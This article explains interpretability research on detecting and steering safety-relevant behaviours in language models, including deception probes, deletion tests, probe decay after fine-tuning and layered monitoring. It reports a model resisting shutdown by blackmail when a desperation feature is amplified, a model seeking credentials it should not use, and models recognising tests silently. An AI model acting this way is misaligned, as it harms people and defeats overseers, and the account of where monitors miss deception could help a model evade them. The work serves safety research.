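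In most strategic deception seen in 2025, models still wrote out their deceptive plans while reasoning. That signal of deception is becoming less dependable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

A feature can be active on a prompt without affecting the reply, even if it affects the reply to another prompt. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that respond to the word "green" and to similar contexts. Both are active when a model is asked for the colour of grass. Inhibiting the second changes the answer from green to red, but inhibiting the first doesn't change it. The first connects mainly to later features for numerical colour codes, and when the model is asked for the code for green, inhibiting this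 feature changes the answer to the code for blue.

Anthropic also gave a language model groups of three to five similar features and tested whether it could pick out the one that would change an answer. The score was the average rank the model gave the correct feature, scaled so that 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when it saw only examples of the text that activates each feature, and improved to 0.381 when it also saw the features' connections to later ones. The test used only ten groups and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, but the results give little support for inferring a feature's effects from what activates it.

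In a safety example from the same work, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to blackmail the person. Of several features related to desperation, only one made it do so when the researchers increased the feature's value. This is a good reason to study that feature first, but it shows only that the feature can induce blackmail. It doesn't show whether deleting the feature would stop a model that already blackmails people.

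### When detection, steering and deletion disagree

The best direction for detecting a behaviour may be a poor one for causing it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared difference-in-means directions with directions from logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe. They used Llama-3.1-8B and studied deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim).

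Logistic regression was best at detecting deception and high-stakes situations in conversations unlike the training data, but difference-in-means was best for steering the model. This pattern did not hold for sycophancy, possibly because the replies differed mainly in their last few words. For high-stakes situations, detection worked best at layer 20 of 32 and steering at layers 6 to 10. Later layers may clearly represent information that the model has already finished using.

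Bajwa and Poesio measured the effect of steering by asking the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour, and by having it write replies that another model rated from 1 to 10. On real conversations about low-stakes matters, strong steering moved the model's judgement of the transcript by 1.34 times the natural difference between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations, but raised the rating of its replies only from 1.67 to 2.38. Steering along a direction can therefore change how a model classifies a situation with little effect on what it does.

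None of the steered conversations originally showed the behaviour, so the experiments tested only whether steering could induce it. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that suppression needs its own evaluation. For example, the direction for unfamiliar names that Che and Li tested in Llama could induce abstention, but abstention barely depended on it.

Redundancy can explain such a gap, but even in a model without redundancy, a direction can detect and steer a behaviour perfectly and still fail the deletion test. Suppose a model represents each request with two numbers. It refuses when the first is above 3, and the second tracks how formally the request is worded. The average harmful request is at (5, −1) and the average harmless one at (2, −5). Their difference is (3, 4), so the unit direction is r = (0.6, 0.8).

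- *Detection* works, because the values along r are 2.2 for the harmful average and −2.8 for the harmless one.
- *Steering* works both ways. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless average gives (5, −1), which the model refuses, and subtracting it from the harmful average gives (2, −5), which the model answers.
- *Deletion* fails. Projecting r out of either average gives (3.68, −2.76), and the model now refuses both.

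The deletion has the opposite of the intended effect because r mixes the cause of refusal with formality, and because a value of zero along r does not mean "harmless". A successful steering experiment would not have revealed either problem. If formality also varies a lot within each group, a researcher can identify and remove that variation before comparing the averages. The direction is then (1, 0), and deleting it stops the refusals. Setting the value along the original r to −2.8 would also stop them. A failed deletion is therefore a reason to check the direction and the replacement value before concluding that the model doesn't use the feature.

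Steering can also suppress a behaviour by making the model more likely to recognise it as unsafe. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety tests, describes a transcript in which the model searches for login credentials it should not use. Steering against a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model pursue its task by ordinary means. Moderate steering towards the same feature also made the search less common, because the model more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering towards such features made the bad action more common. A team that tested only this transcript could have deployed an edit that makes the model more dangerous elsewhere.

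### Ruling a behaviour out

An inactive feature rules out deception only if the feature is active in every case of deception. Deleting a feature rules out deception only if the model never deceives afterwards. No sample of conversations can establish either condition. If a researcher deletes a feature and finds no deception in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, the model could still deceive in as many as about 1 in 1,000. This limit doesn't apply to users who are trying to get around a safeguard, because they don't choose their prompts at random.

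Test conversations may also differ from ordinary ones in ways that affect the model. In audits that did not mention evaluation or monitoring, Anthropic found signs that Claude Mythos Preview recognised the test in 7.6 per cent of its turns, usually without mentioning it. The figure was about 0.3 per cent in internal coding sessions. Inhibiting the directions linked to this recognition in an earlier version of the model modestly increased its cooperation with harmful instructions but had little effect on deception. The difference between tests and ordinary use may therefore matter less for deception than for misuse, at least in that model.

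Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Many apparent examples could be role-play, a trained reflex or a change in what the model treats as true. Without reliable examples, researchers can't measure what share of strategic deception a detector misses, so they can't use the detector to rule it out.

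A developer can sometimes rule out a narrower behaviour. If a model never receives a customer's medical records, it can't reveal them, whatever its features do. The developer can't rule out most kinds of deception this way, though, because the model needs the relevant knowledge to do its job.

### Old tests of a changed model

All these results describe a model at one point in its training. Anthropic tried to explain how post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, had changed Claude Mythos Preview's tendency to misbehave. Features' causal effects often changed during post-training, so a change in a feature's activity could not by itself explain a change in behaviour. There was also no clear correlation between how strongly a feature steered the model and how much its activity had shifted. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases explained more.

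The result of a deletion test can become misleading after further training. Suppose a model refuses when a signal is above 3, and a feature with a value of 4 supplies the whole signal. Deleting the feature stops the refusal. Further training then halves the feature's effect on the signal and adds another route that contributes 3.5. The feature still has a value of 4, so a monitor reading that value would show no change. But the signal is now 5.5, and deleting the feature only lowers it to 3.5, so the model still refuses.

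Detection can also go out of date, and this is easier to measure. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, changed the models and then tested the same probes again. Duan measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Storing the models' weights at lower precision reduced AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3 per cent of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 per cent.

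| Probe | Cases in which AUC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% |
| Refusal | 7.9% |

AUC averages a probe's detection rate over all false-alarm rates, so a small drop in AUC can accompany a larger drop in detection at the false-alarm rate used in practice. For harmful requests, the median AUC fell by 0.024. But with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless prompts, the median share of harmful requests the probe caught fell by 10 percentage points.

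New probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. The refusal probe's stability is encouraging for anyone who needs a detector, but Duan labelled its examples by whether the prompt was unsafe, not by whether the model refused. The experiments also involved no deletion or steering, so they can't show whether an old refusal direction still controls refusal after fine-tuning. A team that relies on the direction for suppression would have to run the deletion test again.

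### Monitors in production

AI companies already use monitors that read activations. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Anthropic's production safeguards combine separate classifiers with linear probes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring. The higher layers are, in order, a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response.

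Other monitors translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one network to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model treated a conversation as a test without mentioning it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description can include information that the activation contains but the model never uses. Lindsey argues that improving, evaluating and deploying activation monitors has become more urgent, because models may leave more of their reasoning unwritten.

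A monitor can be useful without being reliable enough to rule a behaviour out. Suppose a model deceives in 1,000 of a million conversations, and a probe catches 90 per cent of these with false alarms on 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 900 deceptive conversations and 9,990 honest ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. If a slower reviewer with the same error rates checks the flagged conversations, and its errors are independent of the probe's, it passes on 810 deceptive conversations and about 100 honest ones, which is few enough for people to read. The two monitors miss the other 190 deceptive conversations, and could miss many more if both depend on the same by-product of deception.
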